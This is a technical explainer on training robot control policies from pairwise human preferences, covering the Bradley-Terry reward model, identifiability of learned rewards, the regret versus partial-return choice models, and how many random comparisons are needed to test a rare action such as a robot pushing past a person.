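# Pairwise preference feedback for aligning multi-step control behaviour in reinforcement learning

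## How a control policy is trained from pairwise comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine to act by showing people pairs of short recordings of its behaviour and asking which is better. A learning algorithm uses many of these judgements to build a numerical score for behaviour, and the machine then practises until its behaviour scores highly. Much of the research concerns control problems, in which a simulated or real robot has to walk, drive or handle objects, and each movement changes the situation for the next. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also includes learning from ratings, corrections and advice, and which most people know from the training of language models.

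Comparisons take little effort to give, but they are only relative. A person who picks the better of two clips may think both are bad, and the behaviour that matters most may not appear in either one.

### States, actions and reward

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour as a sequence of steps. At each step the agent (the robot, or the program that steers it) is in some state, meaning everything relevant about the situation at that moment. It takes an action, which leads, partly by chance, to the next state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule can include chance, for instance waiting nine times in ten and going ahead otherwise. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory.

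A reward function gives a number to each action in its state, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the return with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The return is the plain sum of the rewards when γ is 1, but late rewards count for less than early ones when γ is below 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximize its expected return, which is the average return over many runs.

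The running example is a robot that carries a cup from one room to another. Each run has three steps, in which the robot lifts the cup, goes through a doorway, and puts the cup down. Lifting and putting down each score a reward of 1 if done carefully and 0 if done carelessly. Under its present policy, the robot does each carefully half the time, independently of the other. The doorway step scores 1 when the doorway is empty, but in 1 run in 100 a person is standing there. The robot then waits nine times in ten, which scores 1, and pushes past one time in ten, which scores 0.

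A perfect run has an undiscounted return of 3. The robot pushes past somebody in about 1 run in 1,000. The scores represent what people want, and the learning algorithm never receives them. Counting a shove as no worse than a clumsy grip is a simplification to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Why not write the reward by hand?

For a toy robot anyone can write the reward down. For real control tasks this turns out to be surprisingly hard. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. For nine of the reward functions they could work out the return of two imaginary drives: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which the car never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. The authors then calculated how many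 kilometres per collision would make driving exactly as good as staying parked. By their rough estimate, none of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

Designers kept crash penalties small because a learner that is penalized heavily for each collision may settle on never moving. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could avoid this by starting from a better policy, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training, and that neither method leaves the final objective wrong.

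Other faults are harder to spot in the formula. Anything the formula omits has no effect on the reward, so a formula that counts progress but not passenger comfort does not penalise hard acceleration or jerking. A reward for progress may also have a loophole, such as letting an agent collect it repeatedly by moving in circles without arriving.

Engineers usually deal with such faults by training a policy, watching it, changing the weights and training again, which is slow. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. One group saw the returns that their weights gave to 15 pairs of clips, along with an expert's preference in each pair. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and policies trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of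 runs. The other group also saw a running score for how well their weights agreed with the expert. They made 44 adjustments, and their policies landed on the pad in 63% of runs. With five people in one group and six in the other, I would not rely on the percentages, but both groups made dozens of adjustments, which is a lot for one small task.

Language models can now write and revise reward code, but policies can still earn high reward while behaving badly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) covers several systems that use language models this way, including tests on a simulated humanoid. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the two raters, who were also authors of the study, judged all nine unnatural. Hand-scripted policies earned comparable reward by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in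 place. In another simulation, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Anyone watching can see most of these failures, although the force on the arm is an exception because it hardly shows on video. The test that revealed the flaws in the driving rewards was itself a comparison of two trajectories. People can often make such comparisons confidently even when they could not give either drive a sensible score.

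### The training loop

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues derived the reward from such judgements. Earlier researchers had tried the idea on smaller problems, and this team scaled it up to neural networks and to robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Their procedure maintains a policy and a reward model, a function that is fitted to the feedback and gives each state-action pair a score.

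The loop begins by running the policy to collect trajectories. The policy is random at first, and in the robot tasks a quarter of the comparisons came from this stage. A program then cuts the trajectories into segments of about 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the robot, and pairs them up. The two segments in a pair generally start from different states, because the procedure does not rely on resetting the simulator to a chosen point.

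To choose which pairs to show a person, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the human judgments. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those for which the models' predictions of the preferred option differed most. They call this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

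A person next watches the two clips side by side. The contractors in the study were given a brief description of each task and told to pick the clip "in which better things happen", judging only what they saw in it. For the Hopper, a one-legged robot, they compared movement to the right first, then height if the clips were about equal. They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and the procedure discards the "can't tell" answers. They typically took three to five seconds to answer.

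Each judgement is stored in a database, and the reward model learns to predict these judgements. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the predicted rewards, just as it would on rewards from the environment. The updated policy produces new trajectories, the person compares segments from them, and the cycle repeats. In practice the stages run in parallel, so the agent keeps training while the person decides, and requests for comparisons become less frequent as training proceeds.

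It is important to keep collecting feedback during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected it all at the start, the policy later reached situations that the early clips had not covered, where the reward model was unreliable. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so volleys continued indefinitely.

### From verdicts to a reward model

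The link between a verdict and a number is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is a close relative of the Elo ratings in chess. Each item has a hidden score, and the chance of preferring one item to another rises with the difference between their scores. For segments A and B, let R̂(A) and R̂(B) be the sums of the predicted rewards along each. Then

P(A ≻ B) = exp R̂(A) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R̂(B) − R̂(A)))

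where ≻ means "preferred to". Christiano and colleagues use no discounting here, which amounts to supposing that people do not mind when in the clip something happens.

Suppose A is a perfect run of the cup robot, with a return of 3, and B is the same except that the robot puts the cup down carelessly, for a return of 2. The formula gives the probability of preferring A as e³/(e³ + e²) = 20.1/27.5, or about 0.73. A person whose judgements follow the model would choose the perfect run about 73 times in 100. The probability would be 0.88 if B had a return of 1, and 0.5 if the two returns were equal. It depends only on the difference between the returns, so returns of 103 and 102 also give 0.73.

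Fitting runs this calculation backwards. The verdicts are known and the rewards are not, so the algorithm looks for rewards that would have made the verdicts likely. It minimises the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ [μ(A) log P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) log P(B ≻ A)]

in which the sum runs over all the pairs in the database. If the person chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. For a tie both are one half. When the model predicts 0.73 for A and the person does choose A, the pair adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss. If the person chooses B the pair adds 1.31. The surprising verdict also exerts a stronger pull on the model: the slope of the loss with respect to the difference in returns is 0.73 in size, against 0.27 for the expected verdict. A tie pulls the two predicted returns together.

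People also make mistakes, even when one clip is far better, so Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is chosen at random. For clips with returns of 3 and 2, this lowers the predicted probability that a person prefers the first from 0.73 to 0.71. The probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the difference in return. Without this correction, a single mistake on an easy pair would produce a very large loss, and training could distort the rewards to fit that answer.

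### What the procedure achieved

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human judgments to train policies on eight simulated robot tasks, and these policies nearly matched ones trained on the true reward. They ran each task only once with human feedback, and one of the authors gave the feedback for two of the tasks. They also tested a program that judged each pair by the true reward. With 1,400 of the program's judgments, the policies did slightly better than those trained directly on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit to movements that usually lead up to success. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent trained on human judgments never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

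The Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, although nobody had a reward function for this behaviour. It learned from 900 comparisons, which took the authors less than an hour.

Muslimani and colleagues report that most preference-based methods still follow this design closely, with additions that reduce the number of labels needed or improve policy training. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adopts the 2017 form of reward model as standard, with segments of 50 transitions. In *MAPL* (2026), a method for robot locomotion, the labels may come from AI models instead of people.

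### Training, aiming and certifying

It is easy to read results like the backflip as showing that comparisons "work". That runs together three questions, which can have different answers.

Pairwise comparisons can train policies that perform well overall on many simulated tasks, but a policy can perform well overall and still behave badly in some situations. The cup robot's average return is now 1.999. If training made it careful with every cup but didn't change its behaviour in the doorway, the average would rise to 2.999 out of a possible 3, and the robot would still push past one person in ten. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar problem. Training on a learned visual reward called Robometer made robot policies better at a drawer task but also made them act on the wrong object more often. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success at least as much and left the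 wrong-object failures unchanged.

Someone may want to use comparisons to teach the robot a single action, such as waiting when a person is in the doorway. But each verdict covers a whole clip, while the policy learns from a score for each step. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that this mismatch badly damages credit assignment, the task of working out which steps led to the verdict. Absolute per-step feedback, a score or label for a single action in its state, avoids this particular problem.

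Once a policy has been trained, a separate question is whether comparisons can certify it. A certificate is a test result that, under stated assumptions, bounds how far the policy can fall short of what people want. Researchers already use comparisons to judge trained policies. *No Free Checker* (2026) describes RoboArena, in which people compare fixed robot policies without knowing which is which, and their preferences are combined into a ranking. A ranking gives no such bound, since a cup-carrying robot that pushes past one person in ten would still come first if all its rivals dropped the cup.

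## What comparisons can reveal about the reward, even with unlimited data

Each comparison rules out some of the rewards a person might have in mind, but different rewards can lead people to give exactly the same answers to every question of a given kind. The reward is then partially identifiable, which means that even unlimited answers to those questions leave several candidates.

This may do no harm. If all the remaining candidates lead to the same best policy, the learning algorithm can pick any of them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a test. Write f(r) for the answers that people would give if their reward were r, and g(r) for whatever an engineer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The answers contain enough information if, for any two rewards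 r₁ and r₂,

f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂).

Whether comparisons reveal enough about the reward depends on which clips people compare, how they choose between them, and what the engineer does with the reward afterwards. Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and people who follow the assumed choice model exactly. A real project has neither, so its engineers will learn less about the reward than the theorems allow.

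### Adding a constant to every step

The simplest ambiguity already affects the training loop of Christiano and colleagues, who showed people clips of equal length. Suppose that clips A and B have n steps each, and add a constant c to the reward of every step. Both returns rise by nc, and

(R(A) + nc) − (R(B) + nc) = R(A) − R(B).

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on this difference, so no comparison between equally long clips can reveal c.

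The constant matters when the agent can influence how long a run lasts, unlike in the cup task, where every run has three steps and every policy gains 3c. For example, a robot might have to reach a charging point five steps away, with a reward of −1 per step and the run ending on arrival. Driving straight there gives a return of −5, and a detour of 50 steps gives −50. Adding 2 to each step's reward changes these returns to 5 and 50, so the robot now does best by never arriving. Yet under either reward, all two-step clips have the same return (−2 under the first, 2 under the second). A person who followed the Bradley-Terry model would therefore choose between them at random in both cases, even if one clip showed the robot approaching the charger and the other showed it driving away.

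Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues encountered this problem in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In small grid worlds where a run could end early, the standard method performed catastrophically until they corrected for the constant c. They suspect the problem partly explains why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often give every run the same fixed length. Another remedy is to let a clip continue past the end of the run, with the agent staying in its final state and receiving a reward of 0. A three-step clip in which the run ends after one step then includes c once, while an ordinary three-step clip includes it three times, so comparing the two gives evidence about c.

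### Potential shaping

A constant is only one of the changes that can leave comparisons untouched. Ng, Harada and Russell described a much larger family in 1999 under the name potential shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and set Φ to 0 in states where the run has ended. For a step in which action a leads from s to s′, the new reward is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

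Each step now adds the discounted potential of the state that the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over a clip of n steps the potentials in between cancel, which leaves

R′ = R + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Over a complete run, the term for the last state disappears as well, either because the run has ended or because γⁿ shrinks towards 0. The return therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The agent's actions can't affect it, so the best policy stays the same.

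In the cup task, with γ = 1, suppose the potential is 2 when the robot stands at the doorway and 0 everywhere else. Lifting the cup now scores 3 if done carefully and 2 if not. Waiting for a person in the doorway scores −1, and pushing past scores −2. Every complete run keeps its old return, including 3 for a perfect run, so comparing complete runs cannot distinguish the two rewards. A robot trained on either would learn to wait. But someone who inspected the new scores individually would see that a careless lift scores higher than a polite wait, and might conclude that the reward model had learned something absurd.

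In tasks that never end, adding a constant to the reward can be a form of shaping. If γ is below 1 and every state has the same potential k, shaping adds the harmless constant (γ − 1)k to each step. When runs can end, final states must have a potential of 0, so this argument fails and a constant can do harm, as it did for the robot looking for its charger.

### What different kinds of comparison determine

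Skalse and colleagues work out what remains unknown about the reward for several kinds of comparison. Their environments have finitely many states and actions, and a known discount factor below 1. To model people who make mistakes, they use the Bradley-Terry model with an extra constant, β, which multiplies every return and so sets how strongly a difference in return affects the choice. They call these mistakes Boltzmann noise.

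The most informative case is a noisy comparison of fragments, meaning segments of any length, including zero. These comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur in the environment. The proof uses a strange pair, a single step and a fragment with no steps at all. The empty fragment has a return of 0, so the probability P of preferring the step is exp(βr) / (1 + exp(βr)), and solving for r gives

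r(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)).

If β is 1 and people prefer the step to nothing 73% of the time, its reward is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Nobody would show a person an empty clip, but the same calculation works for a clip paired with a copy that runs one step longer. It does not work when all clips have the same length, and the unknown constant comes back. (If β is unknown too, the comparisons determine only the product βr. Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes the best policy.)

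Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories reveal less. An engineer can calculate the difference between any two returns from the log-odds, and so knows every return up to one shared constant. A second theorem shows that these returns determine the reward except for potential shaping that gives all start states the same potential, and except for the rewards of steps that cannot be reached from any start state. Neither ambiguity affects which policy is best in the environment where people made the comparisons.

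If people never make mistakes and always choose the clip with the higher return, their choices leave more of the reward unknown than if they sometimes made mistakes. For fragments, multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the ranking, and in some environments no other change preserves it. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Two steps of the first action tie with one step of the second, and the tie fixes the ratio between the two rewards. In other environments no such tie exists, and any stretching or squeezing of the rewards preserves the ranking if it keeps their order and leaves 0 at 0. For complete trajectories, error-free rankings leave at least the scale and the potentials unknown, and the exact extent of the ambiguity is an open question.

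### Why mistakes carry information

Suppose a person ranks three outcomes A, B and C, in that order. The outcomes' values might be 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. In both cases, a person who never makes mistakes chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C.

Suppose the robot has to choose between two actions. One leads to B for certain, and the other leads to A or C with equal chance. If A is worth 10 and C is worth 0, the gamble is worth 5 on average. The robot should take B if B is worth 9, and gamble if B is worth 1. The ranking is compatible with any value of B between 0 and 10, so it doesn't determine which action is better. This problem is common for robots whose actions have uncertain results. For example, A might be a cup delivered quickly, B a cup delivered slowly and C a cup on the floor.

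If a person's choices follow a Boltzmann noise model, comparisons can reveal the sizes of the gaps in value between options, because the rate of mistakes depends on the gap. With β = 1, a person who values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0 picks B over A 27% of the time, but picks C over B only about once in 8,100 comparisons. If the values are 10, 1 and 0, the two rates are swapped. A few dozen answers would usually be enough to tell which case applies.

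Knox and colleagues use a similar gamble to prove that error-free judgements of return may not identify the best policy. In their example, a safe action has a reward of 0, while a risky one has an equal chance of a reward of −10 or a prize. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet the ranking of outcomes is the same in both cases. The problem can also arise without chance, as in this simplified version of another of their examples. A robot can stop at once, with a reward of −3, or take two ordinary steps to finish the job. People who compare single steps will always prefer an ordinary step to stopping, whether the ordinary step has a reward of −1 or −2. But finishing has a return of −2 in the first case, which is better than stopping, and −4 in the second, which is worse.

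Skalse and colleagues point out that their result relies heavily on the precise form of the noise in the judgements, and that many other kinds of mistake would not reveal the size of a difference. For instance, a person might confuse two clips because the camera angle was bad. Under the Bradley-Terry model, such mistakes would imply that the clips were almost equally good, even if one of them showed a serious accident. Knox and colleagues call reliance on such specific noise "an undesirable crutch". That seems to me a fair description of the gamble above, where the two values of B differ only in how often the judge gets it wrong.

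A person could also compare gambles directly. Saying whether B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C would show whether B is worth more than 5. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that consistent choices between gambles determine values up to a shift and a positive scale. Skalse and colleagues extend this result to trajectories, showing that error-free comparisons between probability distributions over complete runs determine the reward up to scale, potential shaping with equal potentials in all start states, and the rewards of unreachable steps. That is enough to find the best policy in the same environment.

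### Moving to a different environment

A robot that learned its reward in one building may have to work in another. If the first building had no stairs, the comparisons contain no information about falling down them, so the learned reward for falling is arbitrary.

The reward can also fail in places the robot has visited many times. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Q depends on an action's average reward, not on how that reward is spread over the possible results. Suppose that carrying a cup quickly succeeds nine times in ten on a dry floor and otherwise ends in a spill. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for a spill averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 9 for a spill. On a wet floor, where half the cups spill, the averages become 0.5 and 4.5, and the second reward would encourage the robot to hurry.

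Skalse and colleagues prove a general version that covers any data one could in principle calculate from Q, including demonstrations by a perfect expert. Wherever an action's results have different probabilities in the new environment, one can choose any average value for that action and find a reward that produces it there while fitting all the old data. The proof redistributes reward over the action's possible results, so it needs rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to, not only on the current state and the action.

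Comparisons of returns avoid this problem, but only if people judge by the result. Someone who does will prefer a success to a spill when shown both, which rules out the reward of 9 for spilling.

### Partial return and regret

All the theorems so far assume that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues call this sum the partial return, and they doubt that people use it. In their example, one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the second clip's total and the crash in the first has not happened yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

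Their alternative is that people judge a clip by its regret, which is the return lost compared with the best available behaviour. Let V\*(s) be the expected return from state s onwards under an optimal policy. If actions have certain results and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip σ that runs from s₀ to sₙ is

regret(σ) = V\*(s₀) − (R(σ) + V\*(sₙ)).

The formula compares what was achievable at the start with what the agent collected plus what is still achievable at the end. Suppose the robot is five steps from its charger and receives a reward of −1 per step. If it drives two steps towards the charger, the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it drives two steps away, the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2. The regret model replaces the returns in the Bradley-Terry formula with negated regrets, and predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the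 time.

When outcomes are uncertain, this formula would count bad luck as regret. Knox and colleagues therefore define the regret of a clip as the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over its steps, where Q\* is Q for an optimal policy. Each term is the optimal advantage A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) with its sign reversed. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse action. A robot that hurries across a wet floor and happens not to spill anything still has positive regret.

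### What judgements of regret would identify

Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons between clips of any one fixed length determine the set of optimal policies. A clip has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the top-ranked clips are exactly those with only optimal actions. Together, these clips show which actions are optimal in each state. The proof uses only the order of the clips, so it holds whether or not people sometimes make mistakes.

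For partial return, they show three ways the same guarantee can fail. If the judgements contain no errors, they may not reveal how large a difference in return is. If the clips are equally long, the comparisons can't detect a constant added to the reward at every step, which matters when runs can vary in length. And if each clip is a single step, the comparisons contain no information about the discount factor, although changing it can change the best policy.

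This does not contradict Skalse and colleagues, who found that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward completely. They assume that the discount factor is known and that people compare fragments of different lengths, while Knox and colleagues assume neither. The guarantee for regret concerns only the best policy in one environment, and two rewards that agree on the best policy can still disagree about which of two imperfect policies is worse.

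The regret model also requires much more of the person than the partial-return model does. They have to recognise, in every state, whether a better action was available, rather than just see what happens in the clip. A passenger can probably do this for a car heading at a wall, but it is much less plausible that someone could do it for the joint movements of a walking robot.

### How people chose in an experiment

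Knox and colleagues tested both models with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The task was to drive a delivery van on a 10 by 10 grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the run. Each move earned −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick, and some cells held a coin worth +1 or a roadblock worth −1. The researchers explained these rewards as sums of money and let people practise driving. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most three moves long.

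The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 people because they did badly on a test of understanding, and another 35 because they at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 usable preferences.

The researchers scored the models by their cross-entropy loss on answers held back from fitting. Guessing 50:50 gives a loss of 0.693, the partial return model had a loss of 0.620, and the regret model had 0.573. These losses correspond to giving the answer the person actually chose a probability of roughly 0.50, 0.54 and 0.56. The regret model did better than the partial return model, but neither predicted individual answers well. A more flexible model, with separate weights for the start of the clip, its rewards and its end, had a loss of 0.548. With the weight on the clip's rewards scaled to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the value of the final state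 and −0.53 for the value of the first, compared with 1 and −1 in the regret model. People seem to have cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the rewards it collected on the way, and to have allowed for where it began only about half as much as the regret model assumes.

The choice of pairs may have widened the gap between the models. In the first stage, the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagreed. The rewards learned from this stage under the partial return model led to policies worse than random driving. Both clips in each pair had the same number of moves before any ending, which hid the penalty for each move, as in the charger example. The researchers then collected a second set, with clips that ended at different times, to help the partial return model. With both sets combined, about 180 preferences were enough for either model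 to produce a nearly optimal policy. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often.

The experiment doesn't show how people treat luck, because the van always went where the driver sent it. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, depending on their instructions. If so, the wording of the question matters. Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose the clip in which better things happen, which sounds more like a question about results.

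Both models also assume that a person can always rank two clips, or at least call them equal. In the van study, as in the earlier work on robots, the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that such an answer can be informative. One drive may be faster and another safer, and a person who declines to choose has shown that two of their aims conflict. The paper's model gives each trajectory a separate score for each aim and adds "incomparable" to the possible answers. However, the researchers prove that with two or more aims, no model that behaves sensibly for extreme differences has a convex loss. A convex loss lets a fitting algorithm reach the best solution by steadily reducing the loss, and without convexity the algorithm may get stuck at a worse solution.

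### Learning an advantage and using it as a reward

If people judge by regret, most published methods have used the wrong choice model, and it is puzzling that they work. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. Both choice models add up a score g over the steps of each clip and put the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula. The score g is the reward if people judge by partial return, and the optimal advantage A\* if they judge by regret. The fitting procedure is the same in both cases, so a method meant to learn a reward will instead learn an approximation of A\* if people judge by regret.

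Using A\* as a reward is harmless if it is approximated without error. The best action in every state then scores 0 and all others score less. The highest possible return from any state is therefore 0, and the agent achieves it only by choosing optimal actions throughout, so the optimal policies stay the same. Potential shaping produces A\*, on average over an action's results, when the potential of each state is V\*(s). The agent learns immediately whether an action was a mistake, instead of many steps later. In simulations on 100 grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less practice with the approximate advantage than with the true reward.

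The danger again comes from adding a constant to every score. This does not change comparisons between equally long clips, so such comparisons cannot ensure that the best score in each state is 0. For the robot near its charger, a step towards it has an optimal advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, so driving one step away and back scores −2. If the learned scores are all 1.5 too high, the same loop scores 1, and the robot can collect points forever by repeating it instead of reaching the charger. If the scores are too low, every loop loses points, and an agent that ought to keep going will try to end the run. Across 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues found that the best loop's score predicted well when using the advantage as a reward would change performance.

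Including clips that continue past the end of a run helped here too. In 30 grid worlds, it moved the best score in each state closer to 0, although not all the way, and greatly improved the policies trained on those scores. Choosing the highest-scoring action in each state avoids the problem, since adding a constant to every action's score does not change which is highest. A program that followed the regret model made all the judgements in these simulations, so the results show what would happen if people judged by regret, but not whether people do.

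Mistaking an advantage for a reward also matters when the robot moves to a new environment. A\* can be calculated from Q\*, so the negative result of Skalse and colleagues applies to A\* too. If hurrying was safe on the dry floor where people made their comparisons, the learned score for hurrying is close to 0, and it remains close to 0 on a wet floor, where hurrying can cause a spill. A reward for not spilling would still be correct there.

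### Acting when the reward stays ambiguous

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the feasible set, the set of all rewards that fit the feedback. Most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. The test of Skalse and colleagues can show whether this is safe, but not how much could go wrong, which Lazzati and Metelli aim to measure.

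They define a loss L(r, x), which is the cost of choosing x if the true reward is r. When x is a policy, the loss can be the difference between its expected return and the best possible one. They then recommend the choice whose worst loss over the feasible set F is smallest:

minimise over x the maximum over r in F of L(r, x).

In the earlier example, suppose that A is worth 10, C is worth 0, and B is known only to lie somewhere between them. Taking B could lose 5, because B may be worth 0 and the gamble is worth 5. Gambling could also lose 5, because B may be worth 10. A policy that takes B half the time and gambles the other half loses at most 2.5 on average, and no other policy has a better guarantee. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. If it is too large, the engineer has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker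 guarantee.

When the method is used to output a reward instead of a policy, the best compromise between the feasible rewards may lie outside the feasible set, so the recommended reward may not fit the feedback.

Finding the worst case can be computationally hard, so how practical this is depends on the problem. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower task of estimating how much better one given policy is than another. They prove bounds on the data and computation it needs, and try it in one small illustrative experiment.

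The guarantee also assumes that the true reward is in the feasible set. That set comes from a choice model, and the van experiment gives some reason to doubt the usual one. If people preferred the car that scraped the wall because it avoided a crash, but the engineer assumed they were adding up rewards within the clip, the feasible set would contain only rewards that make scraping a wall better than driving towards one. It would exclude the true reward, so a worst case calculated over the set would give no protection.

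## Why randomly drawn pairs rarely test a particular action

The identifiability theorems assume unlimited comparisons, but a real project has only hundreds or thousands. The simplest way to choose them is to pair the policy's runs at random. Random pairs mostly show what the policy does often, so they rarely include an action it takes once in a thousand runs, however much people care about that action.

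### What 1,000 random pairs contain

In every 1,000 runs, the cup robot pushes past a person about once and waits for someone about 9 times. A thousand random pairs contain 2,000 runs, so they include about 2 pushes.

| What the pair shows | Chance per pair | Expected number in 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A push in at least one run | 0.002 | 2 |
| A push in one run, with the same lifting and putting down in both | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
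| A push in one run and a wait for a person in the other | 0.000018 | 0.018 |
| A push against a wait, with the same lifting and putting down in both | 0.0000045 | 0.0045 |

In the second row's pairs, the other run nearly always has an empty doorway. These pairs show whether people prefer a push or an undisturbed trip, but the robot has to choose between pushing and waiting when somebody is in the way. An engineer would need about 56,000 random pairs to expect one that directly compares pushing with waiting, and about 222,000 to expect one in which the rest of the run is also the same.

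The counts also shrink as the robot improves. If it pushed past one person in a hundred instead of one in ten, all the numbers in the table would be about a tenth as large.

### How the other steps affect the verdict

Suppose one run in a random pair includes a push, and the judge always prefers the run with the higher return. The push lowers the return by one point, but careful handling of the cup can make up for it. The run with the push wins only if the robot lifts and puts down the cup carefully in that run and does both carelessly in the other, which happens 1 time in 16. It ties if it has exactly one more careful step than the other run, which happens 1 time in 4. It loses the other 11 times in 16.

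So in 5 of 16 pairs, the run with the push does at least as well as the other, and the verdict doesn't show that the judge disliked the push. The other 11 verdicts don't show it either, because a run can also lose through a careless grip. If neither run included a push, each would win 5 times in 16, and they would tie 6 times. The push raises a run's chance of losing from 5 in 16 to 11 in 16, but one or two pairs are too few to detect that change.

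A reward model can detect it by pooling many pairs. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of careful lifts and the number of pushes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with P the probability of preferring the first run,

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

where each x is the difference between the two runs in one feature and each θ is that feature's reward. About 500 of the 1,000 pairs differ in how the robot lifted the cup, and about 500 in how it put it down, so the fit learns those two rewards fairly well from pairs with no push in them. It can then allow for them. If a run with a push and two careful steps meets a run with two careless steps, the model expects the first to win 88% of the time if the push is harmless and 73% if it costs a point. The judge's answer shifts the estimate a little towards one or the other.

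This is why an unmatched pair still carries information about a single action. The method needs enough pairs containing the action to average out the judge's mistakes. It also needs a correct model. If the reward model's inputs don't indicate whether someone is standing in the doorway, the model can't distinguish a push from an ordinary walk through it. It will give both nearly the maximum reward, however many random pairs are added, because about 990 of every 991 such steps are harmless.

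### How a large difference in return hides a single step

In the Bradley-Terry model, if p is the probability of preferring one clip, a small change in that clip's return changes p at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate is also the statistical information that one comparison provides about the reward of a step that occurs once in one clip and not in the other, if the other rewards are known.

| Difference in return | p | p(1 − p) |
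|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |

If two clips are otherwise equal, a push that lowers one clip's total by one point raises the other clip's chance of winning from 50% to 73%. If the clip with the push is five points ahead on its other steps, the push lowers its chance only from 99.3% to 98.2%, so the judge will almost certainly choose it either way. About 38 verdicts at a difference of 5 provide as much information as one verdict at a difference of 0.

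The same quantity gives a rough estimate of how many random pairs are needed. With m verdicts that each carry information I, the standard error of the estimated reward (the typical size of its error) is about 1/√(mI). Suppose the true reward gap between pushing and waiting is 1, and the engineer wants to estimate it with a standard error of 0.5. About 20 matched pairs would be enough if each compared a push with a wait and kept everything else the same. Random pairs measure the gap indirectly, by comparing both actions with an empty doorway, and about 12,000 would be needed. At four seconds per answer, which was typical for the contractors of Christiano and colleagues, the matched pairs would take 80 seconds and the random pairs almost 14 hours.

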